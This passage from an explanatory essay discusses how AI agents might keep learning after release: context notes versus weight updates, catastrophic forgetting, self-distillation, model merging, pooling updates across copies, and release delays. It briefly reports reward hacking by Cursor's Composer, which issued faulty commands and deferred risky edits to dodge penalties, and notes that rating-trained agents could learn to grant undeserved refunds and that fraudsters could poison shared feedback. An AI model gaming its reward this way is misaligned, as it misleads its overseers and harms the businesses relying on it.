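However, the same frozen model has to understand and apply every note. After handling a thousand disputed payments, the woman at the bank may notice at a glance that a customer's story doesn't fit the date on the receipt. She could write that down as a rule, but only after noticing it, and a colleague who read the rule would still be slower to spot the next case. If expertise is largely trained perception, a longer file of notes won't supply it. Patel's saxophone player is an extreme version of the same problem.

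The benchmark results don't settle this, because agents fail even where the lesson is easy to write down. One poker opponent calls every bet, so the lesson is never to bluff and to bet heavily with a good hand. A simulated expert who knew each opponent's habits would win 9.49 big blinds per hand. The best of the twelve systems won 2.86, and five won less with their history than without it, so those five either didn't work out the lesson or didn't act on it.

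Their poor results are therefore weak evidence that text can't hold a skill, and better models may well close much of that gap. A better test would be to let an agent keep notes for a year and then give it kinds of cases it had never seen. If it handled them better than the same model with no notes, however much time both were given, its notes would hold more than facts and reminders.

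## Changing the weights after release

If some of what the woman at the bank learns won't fit into notes, the bank could keep training the agent's weights while the agent works. The agent would then both learn on the job and keep what it learned, a combination that neither a context nor a yearly replacement offers. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting.

### Two deadlines and one shared weight

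Suppose a model predicts how many days the bank has to answer a complaint. It has three weights: s applies to every complaint, c only to those about card payments, and t only to those about bank transfers. The model predicts s + c days for cards and s + t days for transfers. The deadline for cards is 10 days. If all three weights start at 0, training only on card complaints raises s and c equally until both are 5 and leaves t at 0.

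The bank then trains the model on transfers, which have a deadline of 1 day. The model predicts 5 + 0 = 5, an error of 4. Gradient descent lowers s and t equally, since both contribute equally to the error, and stops at s = 3 and t = −2. The model now gets transfers right, but it predicts 3 + 5 = 8 days for cards. This is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting: training on transfers changed s, which the prediction for cards also uses, so the model now gets cards wrong even though it was never shown a wrong answer about them.

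Freezing s would protect the card deadline, but t would have to make the whole correction. With a step size of 0.25, training both weights halves the error at every step, so three steps reduce it from 4 to 0.5. With s frozen, each step removes only a quarter of the error, leaving about 1.7 after three steps. If the model had no t, freezing s would stop it from learning the new deadline.

Changing a model's weights after release involves what researchers call the stability–plasticity trade-off, between keeping old abilities (stability) and being able to gain new ones (plasticity). A frozen model has perfect stability and no plasticity.

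### Backward and forward transfer

To measure both sides of the trade-off, researchers train a model on several tasks in order and test it on all of them after each stage. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after the first i stages, with R(0, j) as the accuracy before any training. For K tasks:

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks k = 1 to K − 1

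forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over tasks k = 2 to K

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on an old task with the accuracy just after training on it. Forward transfer shows how much the earlier tasks helped with one the model has yet to train on. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Tested after | Cards | Transfers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 30% | 50% |
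| Cards | 80% | 35% | 50% |
| Transfers | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| Loans | 50% | 65% | 90% |

Backward transfer is ((50 − 80) + (65 − 70)) / 2 = −17.5 points, so the model forgot a good deal. Forward transfer is ((35 − 30) + (56 − 50)) / 2 = 5.5 points. A model that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, so backward transfer is informative only alongside the accuracy on each new task.

### Replay, adapters and sparse updates

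The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the deadline example, training on both kinds of complaint at once moves the weights to about s = 3.67, c = 6.33 and t = −2.67, and the model gets both deadlines right. But replay requires the old examples, and a bank that licenses a model doesn't have the developer's training data. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the set of examples to replay grows as the model learns more.

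Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small additional set, called an adapter. For a block W with d rows and d columns of weights, the model uses

W_new = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Anyone can remove the adapter and get the old model back exactly. While the adapter is on, though, B × A can change every number in W, so old abilities can still suffer.

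To measure how much learning new facts makes a model forget, Lin and colleagues taught one with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with their own method, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts.

Their model contains a memory layer, a table of a million slots holding trainable numbers, and it looks up only a handful of slots for each token. Before each update, software scores the slots:

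score = share of the new text's lookups that went to the slot × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text that the software has checked, here 1,000, and n is how many of those batches used the slot. If all of them did, the logarithm is zero and so is the score, however heavily the new fact relies on that slot. If none did, the logarithm is 6.9. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores. In effect, the software trains the weights that are like t and not those that are like s.

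This is a large reduction in forgetting, but it was shown in a small model learning trivia, and most existing models have no memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models trained without them. It also reports fast learning with little forgetting, though the balance between learning new material and retaining old knowledge still varied with the task.

### Turning context into weights

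The supervisor's explanation improves the agent's answers for as long as it stays in the context. Self-distillation uses that improvement as a training signal. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run the same model in two roles. The teacher has an expert's worked example in its context and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher gives for the same text. The quantity to reduce is

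sum over outputs y of π_student(y) × log(π_student(y) / π_teacher(y))

Say the student gives the right rule a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%, while the teacher, which has the explanation, gives them 90% and 10%. The sum is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. Once the student has moved to 80% and 20%, the sum falls to 0.04. The bank could then delete the explanation, and the student would still tend to apply the rule. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the student and teacher swapped in the formula.

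On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of cases unaided and 100% when acting as the teacher, so it could learn a lot from its own answers as teacher. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model this way on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the experts' answers directly, made each skill decline as soon as training on the next began.

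They also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its training data ended. After self-distillation, it scored 89% under strict marking and 98% on questions that used the new facts indirectly. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 80% on both. Continued pretraining on the articles gave 9% and 7%, so training a model to predict an article's text is a poor way to teach it the facts. But a model that had the right article in its context scored 91% and 100% without any training.

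Self-distillation took 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. Some student models also started responses with phrases like "Based on the text" when they had no text.

Researchers understand fairly well why self-distillation causes less forgetting. The student practises on answers it might have given anyway, so training has less to change. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves a version of this in a mathematical model of reasoning, where copying a teacher's steps overwrites the student's own routes to an answer and self-distillation preserves them. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a variant, SDPO, that needs no expert because the teacher gets feedback on the model's own attempts. A model trained with SDPO learned a programming task with less forgetting than one trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method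 that compares several attempts at the same task.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and an inner loop trains an adapter on the list. An outer loop then tests the changed model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage, and rewards the kind of list that helped most. This raised accuracy on such questions from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own lists worked better than ones written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

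On puzzles from Chollet's ARC, 29 of the 40 training plans that SEAL chose for itself (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it had practised choosing them. The test used only eight puzzles, with five plans for each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right plan. Somebody also has to supply the outer loop with questions that have known answers.

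A hypernetwork is a network that outputs another network's weights, which removes the need for training at the point of use. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the hypernetwork takes in a document and produces an adapter. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that the hypernetwork learns in advance to imitate the result of distilling a context, so each new document needs only a single pass. *vSFT* (2026) applies the idea to feedback from a supervisor. This is very close to what happened at the bank on Wednesday, where the supervisor explains the rule in words and a network turns her words into a change of weights.

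In principle, this combines the speed of in-context learning with the permanence of weights, as premises 1 and 2 require. *Internalizer* (2026), the largest attempt so far, is much more modest. It generates adapters for a model with 284 billion weights, twenty times as many as in earlier work of this kind. With the adapter and no document, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. For each prediction, the test gave the model the correct text up to that token, so it measures recall of wording. The paper leaves real tasks for later. With one adapter per document, the agent would also still need a way to choose which of 700 adapters to load when a customer writes in.

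### Eight methods on one model

Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two change only the text in the context: GEPA, which rewrites the instructions after reflecting on failures, and the ACE playbook. Four train the weights, namely ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT (a form of self-distillation), GRPO and SDPO. The last two compress context into small or temporary sets of weights, and they changed little in either direction. The results depended on what kind of change the model had to deal with:

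| What changes | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Single facts | Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1 | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
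| A slow trend | Share prices after company reports, trained year by year from 2015 to 2020 | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62% | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on later years |

GEPA's score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. Among the weight-training methods, GRPO did best on changed facts, gaining 1.6 points on average without a matching loss elsewhere. The share-price result is the least reliable, because the average for "later years" covers fewer years as training goes on, and because SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years, no better than chance.

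The finding that self-distillation updates facts poorly may not apply to the original SDFT method. In the version tested here, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, without the new answer in its context, so when a fact has changed, it still gives the old answer and pulls the student back towards it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' original, the teacher has the new answer. But they tested it on facts about new events, which didn't replace older facts, so neither study shows whether the original method can correct a belief the model already has.

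A fourth test used chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, where each step depends on the one before. A playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, but to only 6.7% on ten-step chains.

### Context, weights or both

Fast-Slow Training (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning, Fast and Slow*) combines the two routes. It alternates a round of GEPA, which revises the instructions, with a few steps of reinforcement learning on the weights. The instructions capture the details of the task, so less has to be stored in the weights. On code, maths and fact-checking problems, Qwen models trained this way matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps, and then exceeded it.

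Training a model's weights can harm its plasticity, or ability to learn new things, as well as what it has already learned. When a model trained on maths by reinforcement learning alone was then trained on hard fact-checking problems, its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned maths by the combined method did nearly as well on those problems as one with no earlier training. In a run that switched tasks every 200 steps, reinforcement learning alone added 2.6 points on the second task, and the combined method added 21.3. A bank that trained its agent every night might therefore find after some months that the agent no longer improved.

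In work presented at the ICML 2026 conference, Tiwari and colleagues see no good reason to restrict learning to either the context or the weights alone. Two studies of agents that learn during use give very different impressions of which matters more.

CLaaS ("continual learning as a service") trains an adapter while the agent is working. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) used one processor to serve Qwen3-8B and another to train it on recent conversations, loading the improved adapter as they went. The model had to keep following a set of complicated rules while a second model tried to talk it out of them, changing its approach as the first improved. Across 100 such scenarios, the first model's final success rate was 75.2% when trained with SDPO, compared with 27.2% untrained and 24.1% when earlier examples were put in its context instead.

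Reusing each conversation for several updates made the learning faster, up to a point. With one of the other training methods, performance improved as conversations stayed in the store for longer, up to 25 updates. Beyond that it became unstable, because the model was learning from the behaviour of an outdated version of itself.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found the reverse. Their agent, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a set of everyday apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and the agent learned only from its own attempts. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no learning, 37.0% when GRPO trained its weights, and 49.4% when its earlier successes were put in its context instead. Combining these two methods gave 51.6%. The further gain from that pairing could be chance, but GRPO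 raised the average with all four ways of managing the context. SDPO, which clearly did best in CLaaS, gave 27.1% when used alone, slightly below the rate with no learning.

| Study and task | Context only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallah and colleagues, resisting manipulation | 24.1% | 75.2% | Not tested |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, four settings | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Tiwari and colleagues, hard fact-checking | 10.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% |

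The most likely explanation is that the agents had different things to learn. An agent in a software project or a set of apps needs facts such as where files are and what each command does, and it can copy these from an earlier attempt. Resisting pressure is more of a disposition, and a transcript of an earlier attack may not help much against a new one. This fits the earlier suspicion that notes can record a banking rule better than a trained eye. But it's a guess from two studies that also differ in method, and nobody has run both tasks under one protocol.

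The agents in the four settings also show that weight training can teach an agent to check its work. With past attempts in their context, the agents got quicker but skipped checks. One agent, which had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways, had learned the procedure from these examples, but it asked three roommates for $31.25 each and submitted immediately. An agent that also had GRPO training calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read its requests back before submitting, because rewards had taught it to check the result.

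### From small models to frontier systems

Nearly all these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion weights and ran for days rather than months. Some of the results should still carry over to frontier systems. Larger models also share weights between tasks, so the basic trade-off won't go away. Self-distillation should improve with size because its teacher depends on in-context learning, which is better in larger models. In Shenfeld's tests, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

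That trend covers three sizes on one task. Fallah and colleagues also cite earlier research in which forgetting got worse as language models grew. A frontier model also makes far better use of what is in its context, which could shift the comparison between context and weights in either direction, because the model would have a better teacher to learn from but less need to change its weights. The percentages above are therefore poor predictions for a model like Astra or Opus. They do establish that a model's weights can be updated from experience during use without wrecking the model, at least over a few hundred tasks or training steps.

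### Why everyone gets the same weights

Developers of general models have practical reasons not to change the weights after release. The main one is that a server can handle many customers' requests together because they all use the same weights. If a model has 100 billion weights and takes up 200 gigabytes, separate copies for 10,000 business customers would need 2,000 terabytes, and each customer would need enough requests to keep its own servers busy. Adapters with 1% as many weights would reduce the storage to a manageable 20 terabytes, and servers could share the main model between customers. But what an agent learned at one bank would stay in that bank's adapter unless someone found a way to merge it with the others.

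If the developer instead updated the one shared model, every customer would be affected by every other customer's feedback, much of which is misleading. A customer who gets a refund she wasn't entitled to will probably rate the conversation highly, so an agent trained on ratings would learn to hand out refunds. Some feedback is also hostile, and a fraudster who managed to train the shared model could exploit it at every bank that used it.

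Private information is harder to protect in a model's weights than in notes. A bank can delete a file about a customer, but a weight update mixes her details into a very large number of weights that also affect the model's other outputs. Nobody can simply find and remove those details, and the model might repeat them to a stranger.

Every update also produces a model that nobody has tested. An update that improves how the model handles disputed payments may make it worse at detecting fraud, just as training on transfers spoiled the model's answer for cards, and only a new round of tests would reveal the problem. A note is easier to check and withdraw than an update, and judging by the evidence from Mirtaheri and colleagues, it may provide most of the benefit.

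### Updates every two to five hours

The clearest published exception is Tab, a model in Cursor's code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor's post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) says Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on whether users accept or ignore each suggestion. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

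Cursor gives an example of how the reward works. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth making when

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) > 0

which is true when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming jobs. Each cycle of collecting users' reactions, training, testing and release took about five hours, so Cursor could ship several versions a day. Anthropic's releases in 2026 came 40 days apart on average, though each changed far more.

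Composer also learned to exploit its feedback. Cursor at first excluded cases from training if the model had issued a faulty command, so the model learned to issue one to avoid the penalty when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

As of December 2026, the large general-purpose models still reach users as fixed versions, and no major developer appears to have announced one that trains continuously on live use. Cursor's approach doesn't transfer easily to other work. Programmers react to a suggestion within seconds, whereas a wrongly settled payment may go unnoticed for weeks. Cursor also controls both the model and the editor that records the reactions. Because all its users share one model, the model learns what programmers in general accept. It could learn that people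 dislike long suggestions, but it could hardly learn which of one bank's 700 policy pages are out of date.

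## Pooling what many copies learn

If one copy of the bank's agent gets better at handling disputed payments, the copies at other branches stay the same until they receive the improvement. Premise 3, that what one copy learns reaches the others, depends on how well that transfer works. Geoffrey Hinton thinks sharing learning this way gives digital systems a huge advantage over people.

### Hinton's argument

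In an October 2025 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton asks the comedian Jon Stewart to imagine a thousand copies of one network, each reading a different part of the internet. Each copy computes how its connection strengths should change to absorb what it has read. Because the copies started out identical, they can all apply the average of these changes. Every copy then learns something from text that only one of them read.

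People cannot pool what they learn this way. Hinton compares the brain to a computer whose knowledge works only on its own hardware. A newer computer of that kind has to learn by imitating an older one's outputs, a process he calls slow and painful.

Notes on one of Geoffrey Hinton's talks at Stellar Moments put the content of a sentence at roughly 100 bits. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, which would be equivalent to about ten billion sentences. He compares the copies to a thousand students who each take a different university course and then all know the content of every course.

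### One round of averaging

Suppose four copies of the agent have the same weight of 0.500, and each handles a different customer. The training software computes the gradient on each copy and averages the four:

average gradient = (1 / B) × sum of the B separate gradients

If the gradients are −4, −2, 1 and −3, their average is −2. The gradient of 1 would have lowered the weight on its own, but the other three customers' gradients outweigh it. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves to 0.500 − 0.01 × (−2) = 0.520, and all four copies load the new value. A single machine that processed all four customers before updating would have computed the same value.

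Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. Suppose only one copy in a thousand meets an awkward dispute, which gives a gradient of −4 for this weight, and the gradient is zero for all the other copies. Learning alone, that copy would have raised its weight by 0.04, but averaging raises every copy's weight by only 0.00004. The developer could make the step size a thousand times larger, but this would also magnify the effect of every other customer's quirks.

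Developers can still get a rare lesson into the weights by collecting similar cases and training on them repeatedly, but they have to know that the lesson is worth the effort.

### Which kinds of sharing are routine

Copying a finished model is completely routine, and it is enough to make premise 3 true of whatever the developer has trained in.

Developers also routinely average updates during training. This method, called data parallelism, spreads each batch of training text over many processors. Hinton is describing a result of this method when he says that chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The copies that share updates this way exist inside a training run, where the developer chooses what each one reads and when they all update.

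Merging what released copies learn in different jobs is much rarer, but the bank example depends on it. In *Do AI Copies Really Learn and Share Instantly?*, a physicist writing for the Korean news site OhmyNews complains that Hinton's descriptions give the public the false impression that this merging already happens.

He also objects that copies on different hardware compute slightly different results, because rounding and the order of operations vary. This objection is weaker, since every copy can load the same averaged weights after each round, which stops the differences from building up.

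Some products, such as Cursor's editor, do merge experience after release, though Cursor collects users' reactions centrally. An older example is closer to Hinton's picture. In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained Google's phone keyboard to predict the next word without collecting what people typed. Each phone trained a copy of the model on its owner's text and sent back only the changes to the weights, which a server averaged. Over four or five days, about 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences. However, the model had only about 1.4 million weights, and the next word each person typed showed immediately, with no extra work, whether the prediction was right, while an agent at a bank rarely gets such quick and easy feedback.

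### How much is in a trillion bits

In *Mortal Komputation* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objects that Hinton's argument works only if each copy learns enough from each experience. Sharing multiplies whatever the copies have learned, so if a conversation teaches a copy almost nothing, even a thousand copies may have little to share.

The trillion bits measure the size of the message, so they don't answer this. A customer conversation of 5,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes at most 5,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 83,000 bits, to write down. Any copy with the same weights and training software could compute the same update from the transcript and the verdict on the case, so the update can't contain more information about the bank than they do, though it may fill a trillion bits. If the developer trains only on whether the case went well, the verdict supplies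 at most one bit.

But a sentence can teach more than you would expect from its 100 bits, because the listener already knows so much. For example, the supervisor's few sentences about disputed payments were enough for the woman at the bank.

Hinton also gives a much larger estimate for how efficiently copies share information than for how much more they end up knowing. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, on a talk he gave in June 2025, copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people, while the notes at Stellar Moments give the figure as billions. But he puts chatbots' advantage in knowledge at thousands of times. That is still an enormous advantage, and it includes everything they gain from pretraining on so much text.

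Averaging is useful mainly because it saves copies from repeating each other's work. A person can download a library in an afternoon but would need several lifetimes to read it. A copy that receives an averaged update gets what other copies have already learned from their reading.

### Ten thousand copies on one task

Even when each experience teaches something useful, adding more copies eventually helps very little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where that happens. The gradient from one example is mostly noise. Averaging a few more examples removes much of it, so the software can safely take a larger step. Once a batch is very large, though, two different batches give almost the same gradient, and doubling the batch improves the step very little.

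The relation they found is

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates needed to reach a given level of skill, one after another, and E is the total number of examples used. S_min is the fewest updates that would do with unlimited examples in each batch. E_min is the fewest examples that would do with as many updates as necessary. If every copy contributes one example to each update, E is S times the number of copies, B, and the relation simplifies to

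S = S_min + E_min / B

Take S_min = 1,000 and E_min = 1,000,000, which are invented numbers:

| Copies | Updates, one after another | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101,000,000 |

A hundred copies learn 91 times faster than one copy and need almost no extra examples. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 reduces the updates only from 2,000 to 1,100, and takes more than five times as many examples. The turning point is E_min / S_min copies, here 1,000, which McCandlish and colleagues call the critical batch size.

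This changes the earlier comparison at the bank. The simple formula T = N × t / p gave 10,000 copies a learning time of 100 hours because it assumed that their lessons add up without loss. If each update has to wait an hour for the copies to finish with their customers, 1,100 updates take 1,100 hours, which is 100 more than the woman needed. With an S_min of 100 instead, the copies would finish in 200 hours, well before her. The result therefore depends on S_min, which nobody has measured for customer service.

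McCandlish and colleagues did measure the critical batch size for eight tasks, and their theory predicted it to within about a factor of ten. A simplified version of their estimate is

variance of the gradients / (average gradient)²

In the example with four customers, the average gradient is −2 and the average squared distance from it is 3.5, so the estimate is 3.5 / (−2)², or about 1. Adding many more copies would hardly help with that weight. If the average were −0.1 with the same spread, the estimate would be 3.5 / (−0.1)² = 350. Many copies are therefore most useful when the average gradient is small and the gradients from individual experiences vary widely.

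Harder tasks tend to benefit from larger batches. Useful batch sizes reached tens of thousands of examples for image recognition and millions of time steps for Dota 2. The critical batch size also rises as a model improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to detect in any one example. Both findings support Hinton's view, since they suggest that a great many copies could usefully learn from complicated work at once. They also partly answer Huszár, because a weak signal from each copy can still add up over enough copies. But if the feedback is wrong in the same way everywhere, as when customers reward an agent for refunds they shouldn't get, averaging removes the noise without correcting the error.

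### One model in every job

The relation assumes that all the examples come from one source, such as a single task. Copies that learn different jobs don't duplicate each other's work so quickly.

The 10,000 copies could instead be spread across 1,000 jobs, with ten copies on each. If the jobs had nothing in common and didn't interfere with one another, and the developer adjusted the step size to suit, the model would learn each job as fast as if only that job's ten copies existed. With the same invented numbers, each job would take 1,000 + 1,000,000 / 10 = 101,000 updates. That is about 92 times as many as when all 10,000 copies worked on one job, but the model would end up knowing a thousand jobs. In this case, pooling lets the model learn many more jobs but doesn't help it learn any particular job faster.

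If the jobs overlap, as banking and insurance do, a lesson from one also speeds up learning the other. Someone who had already held a thousand jobs would probably find the next one easier to learn, and the same may be true of a model.

Patel describes this breadth in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagines AI systems doing different jobs throughout the economy and combining what they learn, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. He calls the result a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, and it wouldn't require models to design better models. Sutskever has a similar view and thinks that widely deploying learners like the eager 15-year-old he describes could bring rapid economic growth.

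Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied under the essay that his own date would be the end of 2028. He expects a clumsy first version, in which developers fine-tune the model every week and later every day, increasingly on data from real jobs. This would not require a new way of merging copies, because all the data would go into one training run.

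In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that a model that learns little from each example can compensate by training on far more data than any person sees and using the resulting skill many times. He adds that if learning efficiently from each example takes a great deal of computing, the jump to superintelligence might not be so rapid. Copies of a model that serve a million customers a day produce a million conversations to learn from, and processing those conversations costs money.

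### Merging models that trained apart

Hinton's copies average their changes after every batch. Copies in different companies might instead train separately for months and merge only at the end, which is harder. The simplest method computes how far each copy has moved from the common starting point and adds up the movements:

merged weights = starting weights + scale × sum of (trained weights − starting weights)

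*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding together the weight changes learned on separate tasks can give one model several skills at once. These changes interfere with each other when two tasks push the same weight in opposite directions, which is the physicist's other objection in OhmyNews.

Every ordinary training run averages out disagreements of this kind, which are usually just noise. They matter more when both copies are right. If one bank must answer complaints within 10 days and another within 4, averaging will set a shared weight that holds the deadline to 7, which is wrong for both banks. A larger model can learn both deadlines if its context includes the name of the bank. But a bank whose agent can read the deadline in a policy document gains little from having it in the weights.

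*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reduces the damage by discarding small changes and then, for each weight, averaging only the changes that point in the more popular direction. If three copies want to move a weight by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, a plain average gives 0.3, while this method gives 0.5. On eight image-recognition tasks with a small model, these were the average scores:

| Method | Accuracy |
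|---|---|
| Eight separate models, one per task | 90.5% |
| One model trained on all the data together | 88.9% |
| TIES-Merging | about 73% |
| Plain average of the eight models | 65.8% |

Merging the separate models lost much of what they had learned. Training one model on all the data preserved nearly all of it, so the tasks could fit into a single set of weights, and the losses came from combining separately trained models.

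Later results are better. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight language models with 1 to 64 billion weights each, and found that larger models merged more easily. On tasks that none of the models had trained for, eight large models merged into one often did better than a model trained on all the data together. For its commercial model *Command A* (2025), Cohere trained separate versions in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, then merged them.

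These models learned from prepared training data, and a single developer controlled all of them. No one knows whether merging works as well for agents that have each spent a year in a different office. The models also have to start from the same weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, averaged two networks that had started from different random weights and got a network that performed worse than either. A bank that uses another supplier's agent therefore can't add that agent's weights to the pool.

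Communication is less of an obstacle than the size of the models suggests. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which would take over four hours to send at a gigabit per second. But in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), eight groups of processors trained separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. They communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the resulting language model was just as good.

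### Secrets and local knowledge

A bank may not want to pool its agent's lessons, because what the agent has learned about spotting fraud is valuable to rival banks and even more valuable to fraudsters.

Sending weight changes instead of conversations can still expose what customers said. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started with random data and adjusted it until it produced the same gradient another machine had sent. This recovered the original images almost perfectly and short texts nearly word for word. Averaging over many customers makes the attack much harder. Developers can also use differential privacy, which limits how far any one person's data can move the weights and adds random noise, so that an outsider can't tell whether that person's data was included. But this also prevents the model from learning much from something only one customer revealed.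 Averaging already dilutes such a rare lesson, and the added noise may hide it completely.

Other lessons are useless elsewhere. Patel's example of learning on the job is a video editor who, after six months, understands his preferences and what works for his audience. An editor on another channel would learn from this how to better find out what an audience likes, but following Patel's tastes could make its work worse. Knowing which of the bank's policy pages are out of date is useless to another bank with its own 700 pages, but the habit of checking a page's date before relying on it would help at both.

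Pooling will tend to favour habits of this general kind, because many copies push the weights in the same direction. That might be enough for the claim in the first version, where a company owns the learner. Its agent would arrive at each new bank already experienced and need to learn only the local details, though it would still have to learn them from people who know them.

### A shared notebook

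Copies can also pool what they learn by writing to one set of notes. If the agent at one branch saves the supervisor's explanation on Wednesday, the agents at every other branch can find it minutes later. This is the closest thing in use today to the instant sharing that Hinton describes, and it doesn't change the weights.

Agents that share notes don't have to be copies of each other. In the banking study by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 could use each other's notes, although nobody could average their weights.

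A large fleet would soon have more notes than it could use. If 10,000 agents each handle 50 customers a day and write one note per customer, the store grows by 500,000 notes daily. Most will be duplicates that software can merge, but an agent still has to find the right note among those that remain. A single memory for every kind of problem has already failed to help the coding agents that Cheng and colleagues tested.

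Errors spread through notes as easily as good advice. Averaging weakens both a mistake made by only one copy and a rare lesson, while a shared notebook passes on both in full. If the supervisor on Wednesday had been wrong about the rule, agents at every branch could have been misapplying it by Thursday. A bank could wait to share a note until several branches had confirmed it, but some disputes come up only once a year, so the other branches would have to wait a long time for the note.

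## How fast capabilities could change, with and without learning after release

A note in a shared notebook can reach every branch of a bank within minutes, while a lesson that has to pass through the developer's training takes months. Models that kept learning after release would therefore get each lesson sooner, but they would not necessarily improve much faster, because they might not get more lessons per year. A learner pulls steadily away from its rivals only if it gets more lessons per year than they do.

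### Delay and growth rate

Suppose a developer gathers enough experience each month to add one point to its agent's score on some test of skill. It releases a new version every four months, and each version contains everything the developer had learned up to two months earlier. The bank's agent then has

score = r × (month of the latest release − 2)

where r is the gain per month, here 1. On a graph, this is a staircase. If the agent's weights took in every lesson at once, its score in month t would be r × t, a straight line.

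| Month | Release every four months, r = 1 | Continuous learning, r = 1 | Continuous learning, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 30 | 26 | 30 | 45 |
| 62 | 58 | 62 | 93 |
| 122 | 118 | 122 | 183 |

With the same r, the continuous learner is four points ahead both in month 6 and nearly ten years later. Its lead shrinks to two points on each release day and grows to almost six before the next, averaging four. If continuous learning raises r to 1.5, the lead grows from 7 points to 65.

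Skill might double at regular intervals instead of rising by fixed steps. If it doubles every four months, an average delay of four months leaves the agent with about half the skill it could have had. That gap could decide a contest between two companies, but their agents' skill would still double at the same pace.

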